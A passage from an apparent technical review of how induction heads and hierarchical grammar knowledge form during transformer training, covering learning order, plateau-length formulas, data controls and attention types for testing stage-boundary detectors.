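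The two versions also produced different induction heads. With fixed triggers, the head was active only on those triggers, so the usual prefix-matching test, which uses random tokens, could give a low score to a head that solves the task almost perfectly. With random triggers, the head was active on every repeated token, and the rest of the model had to control whether the prediction followed the copied token or the global statistics.

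### Weight matrices as memories

Bietti and colleagues treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^{\top}.$$

Here $u_i$ is an input vector, $v_j$ is the output vector paired with it, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the pair. The memory works if different vectors are nearly orthogonal, as random high-dimensional vectors are. At the 128 dimensions used in most of the experiments, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09. Suppose $W$ stores two pairs, $v_1u_1^\top+v_2u_2^\top$. Multiplying $W$ by $u_1$ gives $v_1(u_1^\top u_1)+v_2(u_2^\top u_1)$, which is $v_1$ plus a small error. The experimenter can estimate the strength of any pair by computing $v_j^\top W u_i\approx\alpha_{ij}$.

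The team simplified the transformer so that each matrix had a clear function. They froze the token and position vectors, and several of the matrices that move information between them, at random starting values. They also merged the query and key matrices in each layer into one. This left four matrices to train, and the team could write down in advance what each should store.

| Matrix | Pairs it should store | Job |
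|---|---|---|
| $W_K^1$ (attention, layer 1) | each position and the one before it | previous-token head |
| $W_K^2$ (attention, layer 2) | each trigger and the label "preceded by this trigger" | matching |
| $W_O^2$ (output, layer 2) | each attended token and a prediction of that same token | copying |
| $W_F$ (feed-forward layer) | each token and the log-probabilities of its successors | global bigrams |

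For the three attention matrices, they measured recall, the share of the intended pairs for which the right output has the highest score. With $\mathcal{M}$ as the set of intended pairs, it is

$$R(W)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{M}}\mathbb{1}\big\{\arg\max_{j'}\,v_{j'}^{\top}Wu_i=j\big\}.$$

For $W_F$ they used the KL divergence between the true global bigrams and the predictions of that matrix alone.

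Setting a threshold on each curve dates the onset of each part separately, even if the model's predictions haven't improved. But recall depends only on which score is highest, so it can reach 100% while all the scores are still too small to affect the output. A recall date therefore marks when a matrix first has the right content, which may be well before that content affects the output.

Recall also depends on how the model represents position. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) trained two-layer transformers on trigger-token sequences of length 256. In a model with absolute position vectors, $W_K^1$ has to store a separate pair for every position, and it failed to store most of the pairs beyond position 128. In a model with relative positions, the same matrix only has to link each token to the offset −1, and recall exceeded 90%. The first model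 can still predict most outputs because triggers usually first appear early in the sequence, but under a 90% recall threshold, its previous-token head would be counted as never having formed.

### Copying, then matching, then looking back

When Bietti and colleagues trained all four matrices together, the model learned the global bigrams first. The loss on ordinary characters and the KL divergence for $W_F$ both fell in the early iterations. Recall in the copying matrix $W_O^2$ also rose quickly, but this had only a mild effect on in-context accuracy. The complete induction circuit took much longer to form.

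To find out which parts depend on which, the team removed the feed-forward layer, trained only on the predictable output tokens, and froze some matrices for the first 300 iterations. The two attention matrices learned nothing while the copying matrix was frozen. The copying matrix learned its pairs even when attention was still nearly uniform, although accuracy stayed poor. The matching matrix was easier to learn with the previous-token matrix frozen than the previous-token matrix was with the matching matrix frozen. These interventions are better evidence for the order than the curves from an ordinary run, in which one part might precede another by coincidence.

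The order follows from what each gradient can pick up. With uniform attention, the second layer receives $x$, an average over all $T$ tokens in the context. Starting from zero, one gradient step of size η changes the copying matrix by

$$\Delta W_O^2=\frac{\eta}{V}\sum_{j}v_j\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid y=j]-\mathbb{E}[x]\big)^{\top},$$

where $V$ is the number of possible tokens, $y$ is the correct next token and $v_j$ is the output vector for token *j*. If the answer is *j*, then *j* must already be in the context, after the trigger's first occurrence. Other tokens are no more common than usual. The difference in brackets therefore points towards token *j*, and the step stores the pair "*j* in, *j* out". Predictions barely improve, because every other token in the context gets a similar boost.

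Once copying works, attending to the position of the answer raises the probability of the right token. Suppose the trigger is at positions 9 and 50 and the answer is at position 10. An untrained first layer gives each position the average of all tokens up to that point, so the trigger's share of the average is 0.1 at position 10, compared with a mean of about 0.04 across all 50 positions. Training can use this difference to teach the second layer to match the current trigger to positions that contain a trace of it. But all positions from 9 onwards contain some trace, so the second layer's attention is still spread out and the predictions are still close to random. The first layer gets a clear gradient towards attending exactly one position back only after the second layer has begun to learn this match, because looking back one position gives the answer's position a clean copy of the trigger.

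The formal version of this argument assumes a single trigger, uniform probabilities and unlimited data, with one gradient step on each matrix in the order just described. It proves that training in this order is sufficient to build the circuit, but not that the matrices would be learned in this order if they were trained simultaneously.

Muşat and colleagues removed that restriction in a related task, where the model sees $N$ item–label pairs and then has to label one of the items again. In their simplified transformer, the symmetry of the data confines training to 19 directions in the space of weights, however large the model is. They call the coordinates along these directions pseudo-parameters. Three of them grow large and make up the induction head: α for looking back by one token, β for matching and γ for copying. The team dates each by the first time it exceeds 1/2. With these three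 training simultaneously and the other 16 fixed at zero, they proved that

$$T_\gamma<T_\beta<T_\alpha,\qquad T_\gamma=\Theta(N),\quad T_\beta=\Theta(N^2),\quad T_\alpha=\Theta(N^2),$$

where Θ means growth at that rate, up to constant factors. The quadratic growth in the whole circuit's emergence time therefore comes from matching and looking back. Copying takes time only in proportion to $N$, so a longer context pulls its date further away from the other two. In an experiment, fixing the other 16 pseudo-parameters changed the dynamics little and made the induction head form slightly sooner.

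The model learns to copy first, then to match, then to look back, which is the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses these steps. This order agrees with the two-step calculation of Edelman and colleagues, in which the second layer also begins to respond to matches before the first layer favours the previous token. The order may be different for text. In the trigger-token task, an ordinary character's successor depends only on that character, so a previous-token head is useless until the rest of the circuit can use it. In English, the last two letters predict the next one better than the last letter alone, so a previous-token head could be useful much earlier.

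### How global bigrams delay the circuit

Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer learns first because the current token reaches it directly and is a strong clue, whereas the output of untrained attention is mostly noise. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* adds that the memorised pairs then slow the learning of the induction circuit. In its two-layer experiment, common tokens, but not rare ones, have a usual partner that the model can memorise. Memorisation was nearly complete before the three components of the induction head had changed much.

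Let $f_r$ be the proportion of rare tokens and $f_v$ the proportion of common tokens that have an unusual partner in the current sequence. Once memorisation is complete, the average gradient on the induction circuit shrinks by the factor

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v .$$

If both proportions are 0.1, the factor is 0.19. On the other 81% of the data, the memorised partner is already correct, so the loss is close to zero and the induction circuit can reduce it almost no further. The result holds in the limit of strong memorisation and a large vocabulary.

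In the original trigger-token task this effect should be weak, because global statistics barely help predict outputs drawn uniformly. When Bietti and colleagues drew the outputs from the global bigrams instead, recall was lower for copying and matching but about the same for the previous-token matrix, and the model did worse on unusual outputs. They suspected that well-predicted tokens contribute little gradient to the induction circuit, and the later theorem proves this for its own setting.

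A part can also be in place for some time before it changes the model's answers. Wang and Sato derived the final score (before the softmax) of each candidate token $v$ after the current token $q$, for a hand-built model with sharp attention. Leaving aside a small correction for the start of the sequence, it is

$$\xi_v\approx\log\pi_b(v\mid q)+\tau\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'}f(v')},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the global bigram distribution, $f(v)$ counts how often $v$ has followed $q$ in the context, and τ is the strength of the copying matrix. Suppose the global favourite has probability 0.5 but has not followed $q$ in this sequence, while the token that always has followed it has a global probability of 0.01. Their scores are −0.69 and −4.61 + τ, so the model's top prediction changes only when τ passes 3.91. For a token with global probability 0.1, the change comes at 1.61. As τ grows, accuracy on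 different pairs would improve at different times, even though the same circuit produces all the improvements.

### Clamping parts during training

Measuring recall requires a matrix with a known function, and standard transformers rarely have one. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a method called clamping, which does not require interpreting the weights. At every training step, they set selected activations to the values that a finished part of the circuit would produce, and let the rest of the network learn with those values in place.

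The task was to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had two labelled images of different characters, followed by another image of one of them, and the labels changed from sequence to sequence. The loss of a two-layer attention-only transformer first plateaued at ln 2, where the model divided its probability between the two labels in the context rather than among all five possible labels. The loss then dropped suddenly, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

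A toy model shows why clamping is informative. Suppose gradient descent adjusts three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ to make their product equal to 1, with loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. The gradient moves $a$ at the rate $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, because $b$ and $c$ are small. With $b$ and $c$ clamped at 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times higher, and $a$ approaches its target without a plateau. Singh and colleagues used a version with vectors, and then looked for parts of the transformer that would also learn without a plateau once everything else was in place.

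For these experiments, the team kept only the strongest second-layer head. When they gave the network a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the start, the loss still dropped suddenly, with a similar profile, so the common practice of dating the circuit by that pattern alone may be misleading. Clamping the whole first-layer computation shortened the drop from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000. When the team clamped the entire matching operation, the network learned copying smoothly. Clamping copying left a short plateau and a quick drop, which largely disappeared when the team clamped the first layer too. They concluded that the sudden drop results from the interaction of the previous-token computation, matching and copying.

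Matching was slower to learn in isolation when there were more characters to tell apart, but copying was unaffected. Adding more possible labels made copying much slower to learn, but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full network's loss, so the loss curve alone could not have shown which part was responsible.

The finding that copying can be the bottleneck is compatible with the theory in which copying forms first. The other parts need copying to be in place before they can make progress, so a delay in copying delays them too. Bietti and colleagues similarly attribute the slower learning with few or rare triggers to the copying matrix.

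Clamping measures how long one part of the circuit would take to learn if the others were already finished. This time is much shorter than in the full network, and it does not show when the part begins to form in an ordinary run. Clamping is most useful for showing which parts can delay the others. To date those parts in the original run, the experimenter still needs a measurement such as recall at each checkpoint.

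### A target with two learning times

In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) calculated how long a model stays on the plateau between learning a fixed pattern and learning an in-context one. Their tokens are random numbers, and the model has two outputs. One should reproduce the token two places before the current one, which is a very simple 4-gram rule. The other should reproduce the output of an induction head, an average of earlier tokens weighted by how well their predecessors match the current token. Each output has its own loss, so both learning times are known even if the total loss obscures them.

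The team trained the first layer on its own until it attended to the previous token. They then trained the second layer, which has one head for each component. The 4-gram component lost at least 99% of its initial loss within a time that does not grow with the context length $L$. At that point, at least 99% of the induction component's loss remained. The plateau that followed, and the time until the induction component had also lost 99%, both have the order

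$$T=\Theta\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha^\star)^2\,L\,\ln(1/\sigma)}{w^{\star 2}}\right).$$

Here $\alpha^\star$ is the weight of the 4-gram component relative to the induction component, σ is the size of the initial weights, and $w^\star$ determines how selective the target's matching is. Up to constant factors, the plateau doubles in length if the context length doubles, or if σ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, which doubles the logarithm of σ. Raising $\alpha^\star$ from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long.

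The logarithm comes from the way attention compares tokens. The matching score is the product of a query weight and a key weight, which share the same value $w$ throughout training. While $w$ is small, the gradient on each weight is proportional to $w$, so both grow exponentially from σ and take time proportional to ln(1/σ) to reach a useful size. The 4-gram head selects tokens by position, using a single parameter that enters the score linearly and can grow at full speed from the start. The simplified models of Bietti and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues merge queries and keys into one matrix, which removes this source of delay.

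The formula makes the source a useful but demanding test for stage detectors. At the start of training, the induction component's loss is smaller than the 4-gram component's by a factor of the order of $\alpha^{\star2}L$, which is 40 in the example run. A detector that uses the total loss therefore has to find a small second drop after a much larger first one. The plateaus also depend on the optimiser. In a version with 100 dimensions, plain gradient descent never left the plateau during the run, while Adam escaped it but went through several plateaus while learning the induction component. A detector that reported a boundary at the end of each plateau would find more boundaries than the source has components.

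This analysis cannot show whether the previous-token computation would otherwise form last, because that computation is finished before the second layer starts training. Wang and colleagues also trained both layers of a standard two-layer transformer together on Wikipedia text. Its position parameters grew first, and the loss left a plateau as the query and key weights grew. This order agrees with the predicted difference in speed, but the size of the weights does not show that an induction head had formed.

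### Different circuits with the same behaviour

Dating a part also requires knowing where in the network to look for it. When Bietti and colleagues gave each layer four heads, one first-layer head handled most of the previous-token attention, while several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour. Singh and colleagues found similar redundancy. Their strongest induction head reached about 98% accuracy without the others, and the others together did as well without it. Each second-layer head could learn the task when trained as the only active one, but the sudden drop in loss came at a different time for each. The date assigned to the induction head in such a network therefore depends on whether the experimenter follows one head, the strongest head at each checkpoint or the combined effect of all the heads.

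With more layers, training can produce different circuits. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* describes three competing circuits, with the previous-token head and induction head in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The initial weights determine which one wins. The team varied the initial strength of matching in the 1–2 and 2–3 circuits and mapped which circuit won for each combination.

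The circuit with the strongest start did not always win. A strong start for the 2–3 circuit tended to favour that circuit. But strengthening the matching component of the 1–2 circuit seemed to help the 1–3 circuit, which doesn't contain that component. The 1–2 circuit won only when the matching components of both the 1–2 and 2–3 circuits started strong. The team's explanation is that the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits share a previous-token head in layer 1, so they help each other, while the 2–3 circuit competes with both for the layers. A strong 2–3 circuit may hold back the 1–3 circuit long enough for the 1–2 circuit to win.

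Since any of the three circuits can become dominant, it is safer to define the event being dated by the function that appears, and to search all layers for it. The same work offers a way to find the circuit without guessing it in advance. The team projected a trained model's weights onto the interpretable directions allowed by their theory, then removed each direction that did not affect performance. On a task that requires two lookups in a row, this recovered complete circuits, including small extra components that improved accuracy slightly by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. However, the main theorem requires the memorised associations to be interchangeable, and character bigrams from Shakespeare are not, because each character has its own frequency and its own set of likely successors.

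## What makes an induction head form earlier, later or not at all

A detector's boundary can fall near a known onset by coincidence. A test is stronger if the experimenter can move the onset and check whether the reported boundary moves too, or prevent the circuit from forming and check whether the boundary disappears. Removing the unigram signal from Markov chains provides this kind of control for the token-counting plateau. Several other controls act on the induction head itself.

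### Batch size and context length

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider studied when induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text. They varied the context length and the batch size, which is the number of sequences the model processes in each training step. Most of their models were two-layer transformers with 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of web text. They also trained models with 125 and 350 million parameters and included six published Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

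At each checkpoint, the team recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. They fitted three connected straight lines to the resulting curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the final plateau. The onset is the first knot, where the flat start meets the rise. A regression over 35 models gave

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $U$ is the number of training steps before the onset, $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the context length in tokens. Model size had no significant effect.

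With $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$, the numerator is about 574,000 and the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5, or 205. The onset should therefore come after about 2,800 steps. Each step covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the model will have seen about 46 million tokens by then.

Larger batches and longer contexts make an induction head form after fewer training steps but more tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps needed by 23% and raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length reduces the steps by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

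The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. This is slightly inflated because both numbers are $U$ times $BC$, and $BC$ is known in advance. When fitted to 80% of the models, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in onset step among the rest. In the worked case, the average onset across three random seeds was about 3,200 steps. Checkpoints at that point in training were 10 million tokens apart, or about 610 steps, so the prediction matches the observed onset to within the precision of the measurement.

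The formula also depends on how the experimenter defines the onset. When the team defined it by how accurately the model continues a repeated random sequence, the fitted constants changed, and the formula gave an onset of about 9,200 steps for the same settings. Accuracy improves only once the right token ranks first, so it doesn't capture the long period in which that token rises from near the bottom of a list of 50,000.

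### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads. Such short stretches of text contain hardly any repeated pairs, so the team varied repetition separately by selecting stretches with or without a repeated pair. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the stretches contained a repeated pair. Above that level, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but did not significantly change the onset. Defining onset by a fixed threshold would have confused these two effects, because a slower rise also crosses the threshold later.

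For finer control, the team defined two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already occurred in it. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5.

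The team then trained 60 models on synthetic sequences of 64 tokens, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. The program took its transition probabilities from web text, generated the first half of each sequence without repeats and imposed the chosen values on the second half. Induction heads formed in one region of the grid and not in the other, with a fairly clear boundary at

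$$r = 0.156\,f^{-0.378},$$

where $f$ is the frequency, $r$ is the reliability, and the predicted prefix-matching score is 0.5. At a frequency of 0.1 the required reliability is 0.37, and at 0.01 it is 0.89. Reliability matters more than frequency. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, a head formed, though the fitted formula predicts a weak one. With the values swapped, the number of repeated pairs is the same, but no head formed.

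This boundary does not carry over directly to text. In the team's web text, stretches of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07, far below the 0.30 that the formula requires. Models trained on that text with a context of 64 tokens formed induction heads anyway, probably because text repeats some pairs, such as the parts of a name, much more reliably than others, while the program applied one rate to all tokens. The grid is still useful for testing detectors, because two models on opposite sides of the boundary can have nearly identical training data.

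Finally, the team designed nine Markov sources to test which properties of the transition table matter. The sources differed in whether the next token depended on the current one, whether tokens fell into categories with similar successors, and whether the overall token frequencies were uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian (a few very common tokens and many rare ones, as in language). No source produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.1. All six sources with dependence between neighbouring tokens produced them when both were 0.9. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only the Zipfian source with both dependence and categories produced them.

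The three sources without dependence never produced a high prefix-matching score, but this result is harder to interpret because their next tokens were also much less predictable, with an entropy of 9.5 to 13.3 bits compared with 6.2 to 6.5 for the others. Also, with heavy repetition, the models trained on these sources scored well on other measures of induction, including accuracy, so the models may have learned a different mechanism that the prefix-matching score does not detect.

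### Why longer contexts can also delay the head

In other tasks, longer contexts clearly delay the onset. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained transformers on associative recall. Each sequence lists $n$ pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model has to output its partner. The time to reach 5% accuracy followed

$$t = 0.55\,V^{0.79}\,n^{2.25},$$

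where $V$ is the number of possible tokens. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait about 4.8 times as long, while doubling the vocabulary makes it 1.7 times as long. The exponent for $n$ is close to the quadratic growth that Muşat and colleagues proved for a similar task.

A simpler task shows where the delay comes from. The model receives $T$ random vectors of dimension $d$ and has to apply a fixed linear transformation to one of them, always at the same position. At first its attention is uniform, so the relevant vector gets only $1/T$ of the weight and the output weights learn slowly. The attention weights cannot improve until the output weights have learned something, just as matching cannot develop before copying in the trigger-token task. The loss drops once both sets of weights improve together. The plateau before this drop lasts for a time roughly proportional to $T\sqrt d$.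 If the relevant vector appears four times in the sequence, the plateau is about as long as for a sequence a quarter of the length.

Repetition had a similar effect in associative recall. Repeating the queried pair within a sequence made the skill appear up to four times sooner, and using some queries more often across the training set made it appear up to twice as soon. Zucchet and colleagues measured both effects on test sequences without repetition. Too much repetition taught the model a shortcut that fails on those sequences, such as choosing the most frequent partner token in the context. Increasing repetition could therefore lead the model to learn a shortcut instead of an induction head, and a detector might correctly report a boundary for the shortcut.

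*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* offers a way to reconcile these results with the ones on text. With a longer context, the model sees more tokens in each step and the text contains more repeated pairs, but the right earlier token is harder to find. In ordinary language modelling, the model learns from a prediction at every position, and the first two effects seem to outweigh the third. Associative recall has one answer per sequence, so a longer list adds distractors without adding predictions.

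If this is right, the benefit of longer contexts on text should eventually run out, and there are signs that it does. In one series of runs with contexts up to 4,096 tokens, the onset appeared to come later again at the longest contexts, though the team has not established the cause or shown that the reversal is systematic. At a batch size of 16, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered the average onset over three seeds by only about 11%, while the formula predicts 35%. Using the formula to set expected boundaries for models with much longer contexts would be risky.

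Markov chains fall between the two cases. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reduced a two-layer transformer to a few parameters. Two of them control the induction head: δ sets how strongly the first layer looks back by one token, and β sets how strongly the second layer matches. For sequences of length $N$, close to the token-counting plateau, they grow at the rates

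$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3N},$$

where $H_N = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$ is close to ln $N$, and $I$ and $F$ are positive constants of the source. The onset time is therefore proportional to $N/\ln N$ when the model predicts only the last token. Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens makes it about 3.2 times as long. The growth is slower than in associative recall, possibly because each of a small number of tokens recurs many times in a long chain, whereas the queried pair in the recall task normally occurs once.

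The constant $F$ comes from a slight tendency of random chains to return to the token before the current one, which gives the first layer an early training signal to attend to earlier tokens. To remove this effect, the team generated each sequence and then redrew its second-to-last token. As the theory predicted, β still grew in proportion to training time, but δ now grew with the square of training time. A small change to the data can therefore slow the start of one part of the circuit.

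### Training on a fixed set of chains

Edelman and colleagues drew a new transition table for every sequence. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, drew a fixed set of $K$ tables before training and generated every sequence from one of them. A model can then do well either by estimating the transition probabilities from the context, as an induction head does, or by memorising the $K$ tables and using the context to work out which one is in use. Park and colleagues call the first approach inference and the second retrieval. Each can use either token counts or pair counts, so there are four strategies.

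Suppose two training chains differ only in the probability that 1 follows 1, which is 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. After the context 1 1 1, their likelihoods are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.5² = 0.25, which gives them weights of 0.76 and 0.24. Retrieval therefore predicts another 1 with probability 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5, or about 0.81, while inference gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. Retrieval is the better strategy on the training chains because it chooses between fewer possibilities. On a new chain where the true probability is 0.7, retrieval's prediction would approach 0.5 as the context grew, because the 0.5 chain makes such a context more likely than the 0.9 chain does. Inference would approach 0.7. Testing on new chains therefore distinguishes the strategies.

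Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on different numbers of Markov chains, from 4 to 2,048, each over ten tokens. After 839 steps, models trained on few chains did well only on those chains. The error on new chains fell abruptly at around 64 training chains, and above that number the models did almost as well on new chains as on the ones they were trained on. Near this threshold, the induction behaviour was temporary. With 64 chains, it replaced token counting, but after about 1,000 steps the model drifted towards retrieving its training chains, and its predictions for new chains got worse again.

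A detector that uses only the training loss could easily miss these changes. In one model trained on 128 chains, the loss fell smoothly while performance on new chains changed sharply. The team approximated the model's output at each checkpoint by a weighted average of the four strategies. The weights, fitted only on training chains, showed one strategy replacing another and also predicted the changes on new chains. They describe the model's predictions, so they show when its behaviour changed but not when its circuits did.

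The threshold also depends on the model's width and the number of possible tokens. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains (1,024) before the induction strategy appeared. The team attributes this to wider models memorising the tables faster. With only two possible tokens, the tables are so easy to store that even 2,048 chains were almost never enough.

### A race, then a limit on memory

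Gibson and colleagues studied the same kind of source and found two thresholds with different causes. Below about 94 chains, the model went from token counting to retrieval and never formed an induction head. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it formed one and later replaced it with retrieval. Above 7,000, the induction head should be permanent.

The lower threshold depends on whether the model memorises the chains or forms an induction head first. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, but forming an induction head does not. Once one circuit predicts better, the model relies on it more and the other receives a smaller gradient. A small early advantage can therefore determine which circuit the model uses, even if the other would eventually have predicted better. In tests of this explanation, slowing the learning of previous-token attention, without changing what the model could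 compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the model which chain each sequence came from, which made retrieval easier to learn, raised it about tenfold.

At 94 chains, among runs that differed only in their random seed, some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. These runs are useful for testing detectors because a boundary that appears in both groups cannot be due to the induction head.

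The upper threshold depends on how many tables the network can store and recall. As the number of chains $K$ approaches it, the time before retrieval takes over grows roughly as $1/(7{,}000-K)^2$. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from this growth, because no finite run can show that a head is permanent. A separate estimate, based on the fraction of chains memorised, gave about 5,000. In a simplified model of the retrieval circuit, the limit depended mainly on the size of the vector that identifies the chain and on the MLP layer that turns this vector into a prediction.

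A previous-token head can also appear without an induction head. When the model retrieves using pair counts, its first layer attends to the previous token, as in an induction circuit. The second layer then averages over the whole sequence to form a summary of the chain, whereas an induction head attends only to matching positions. Inserting the summary from one sequence into another made the model predict according to the first sequence's chain. The appearance of a previous-token head therefore marks when the model changes from token counts to pair counts. To detect an induction head, the experimenter has to measure matching in the second layer.

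### Relabelling the tokens

The number of chains matters because a model can associate particular tokens with memorised probabilities. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) broke that association by randomly relabelling the chain's 30 states for every sequence. A model trained on one transition table with relabelling predicted new chains about as well as a model that saw a new table for every sequence, whereas without relabelling it memorised the table. Relabelling is a convenient control for a detector test because it switches the outcome from memorising to inference without changing the underlying chain.

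Model width also mattered. When trained on many chains, models with vectors of 32 numbers or fewer neither memorised the tables nor learned to infer them, and their attention stayed mostly uniform. Wider models formed induction heads when trained on enough chains and memorised the tables when trained on few.

In another experiment, Lepage and colleagues gave the tokens new random vectors for each sequence, so that the model could work with more states than it had seen in training. Induction heads no longer formed, probably because each token's identity was spread over all the dimensions of the residual stream, leaving no separate space for the previous-token head to write into. They formed again when the team added empty dimensions to every vector and enlarged the network at the same time, so the experiment does not show whether the extra space alone would have been enough.

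### Softmax and linear attention

The form of the attention function may determine whether the change is abrupt. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed the previous-token head, which they call a copy head, on its own. In their task, a single attention layer has to output the previous token at each position. They calculated the most probable attention pattern given the training data and a prior over the network's weights, and compared ordinary softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights.

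With softmax attention, the favoured pattern jumped from uniform attention to looking back one token at about 300 training sequences, and the loss dropped abruptly. With linear attention, the model first went through a continuous transition to averaging over all positions. It then shifted gradually to looking back, without a second transition. Networks trained in the usual way closely matched both predictions.

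The shape of the softmax function helps explain the difference. If one position out of 25 has a score higher than the rest by $s$, its share of the attention is $e^s/(e^s+24)$. Raising $s$ from 0 to 1 increases the share only from 0.04 to 0.10, but raising it from 3 to 4 increases it from 0.46 to 0.69. The prior penalises large scores, so a slight preference for the previous token adds more to the penalty than it improves the fit, while a strong preference can improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Uniform attention and attention to the previous token are therefore separate minima of the loss in the theory. More data lowers the second minimum until it falls below the first, and the best solution then changes abruptly. With linear attention, the share grows in proportion to the score, so the solution can change smoothly.

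Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax transition gives no warning before it happens. Their theory varies the amount of training data, and each point on its curves is a separate network trained to the end, so the conclusion does not rule out detecting an approaching stage boundary within a single run. In such a run, Edelman and colleagues saw the alternating pattern in the position weights before the loss dropped, and the parameters β and δ in the simplified transformer of Gibson and colleagues grow steadily during the plateau. A smooth change with more data also does not guarantee a smooth change over training steps, so an experimenter who wants to use linear attention as a control without a sharp boundary would first have to check that the run lacks one.

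## Grammars with a fixed tree: learned level by level or all at once

In the Markov chains above, the next token depends on a few earlier tokens at fixed distances. In a context-free grammar, it can depend on whole phrases, each of which stands for a latent symbol that may appear in many forms. These grammars are easiest to analyse when all their derivation trees have the same shape, because the experimenter then knows in advance which tokens share a parent, a grandparent or only the root. Theory and several experiments suggest that transformers learn such fixed-tree grammars from the bottom of the tree up, one level at a time. However, in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) found two-level grammars that transformers learn in a single step.

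### The random hierarchy model

The theory of level-by-level learning comes from *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024). The paper's training data come from the random hierarchy model, a family of grammars in which every tree has $L$ levels of rules and every symbol produces exactly $s$ symbols on the level below, so a sequence has $s^L$ tokens. Each level has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols, and each latent symbol has $m$ equally likely rules. The rules are drawn at random before training, but no two symbols can produce the same string, so the children always determine their parent.

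The network has to predict the last token from all the others. With $s = 2$ and $L = 3$, a sequence has eight tokens. The eighth shares a parent with the seventh, a grandparent with the fifth and sixth, and only the root with the first four.

Tokens are more strongly correlated the closer they are in the tree. For two positions, the correlation of a pair of tokens is the probability that they occur together minus the product of their separate probabilities. If the lowest common ancestor of the two positions is at level ℓ, counting upwards from the tokens, the typical size of this correlation is

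$$C_\ell\approx\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3m^{2\ell-1}}},\qquad f=\frac{m}{v^{s-1}},$$

where $f$ is the share of all possible strings of $s$ symbols that the rules allow. Each additional level divides the correlation by $m$, because there is one more random choice of rule on each of the two branches. All positions below the same ancestor have equally strong correlations with the last token, so a plot of correlation against distance looks like a staircase.

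### When a level stands out from the noise

A network can use a correlation only if the training data show it clearly enough. With $P$ training sequences, chance fluctuations in the estimated correlations have a size of about $1/(v\sqrt P)$. The correlations at level ℓ exceed this noise once $P$ passes

$$P_\ell=\frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-f}.$$

Cagnetta and Wyart argue that the network learns each level at roughly this point. Below $P_2$, it can use only the last token's immediate siblings. Above $P_2$, it can also detect how neighbouring pairs (for $s = 2$) correlate with the last token. Pairs with the same parent have the same correlations, so the network can group them and represent the parent. It can then build the next level from the grouped symbols.

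This takes far less data than memorising whole contexts. With $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, the grammar can produce about 67 million different sequences of eight tokens, but the threshold for the third level is only 1.4 million training sequences.

The grammar also supplies approximate reference losses. Suppose the network knows the sibling of the last token. The true last token is of course possible. For each of the other 31 tokens, the chance that the rules allow it next to this sibling is 255/1,023, because 255 of the other 1,023 pairs are legal. On average, 1 + 31 × 255/1,023 = 8.7 candidates remain. The same reasoning applied to higher levels gives

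$$N_\ell=1+\frac{(v-1)(mN_{\ell-1}-1)}{v^s-1},\qquad N_0=v,$$

and ln $N_\ell$ is an upper bound on the reference loss, since the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. The values for this grammar are as follows.

| Highest level learned | Preceding tokens used | Training sequences needed | Bound on the loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 340 | 2.17 |
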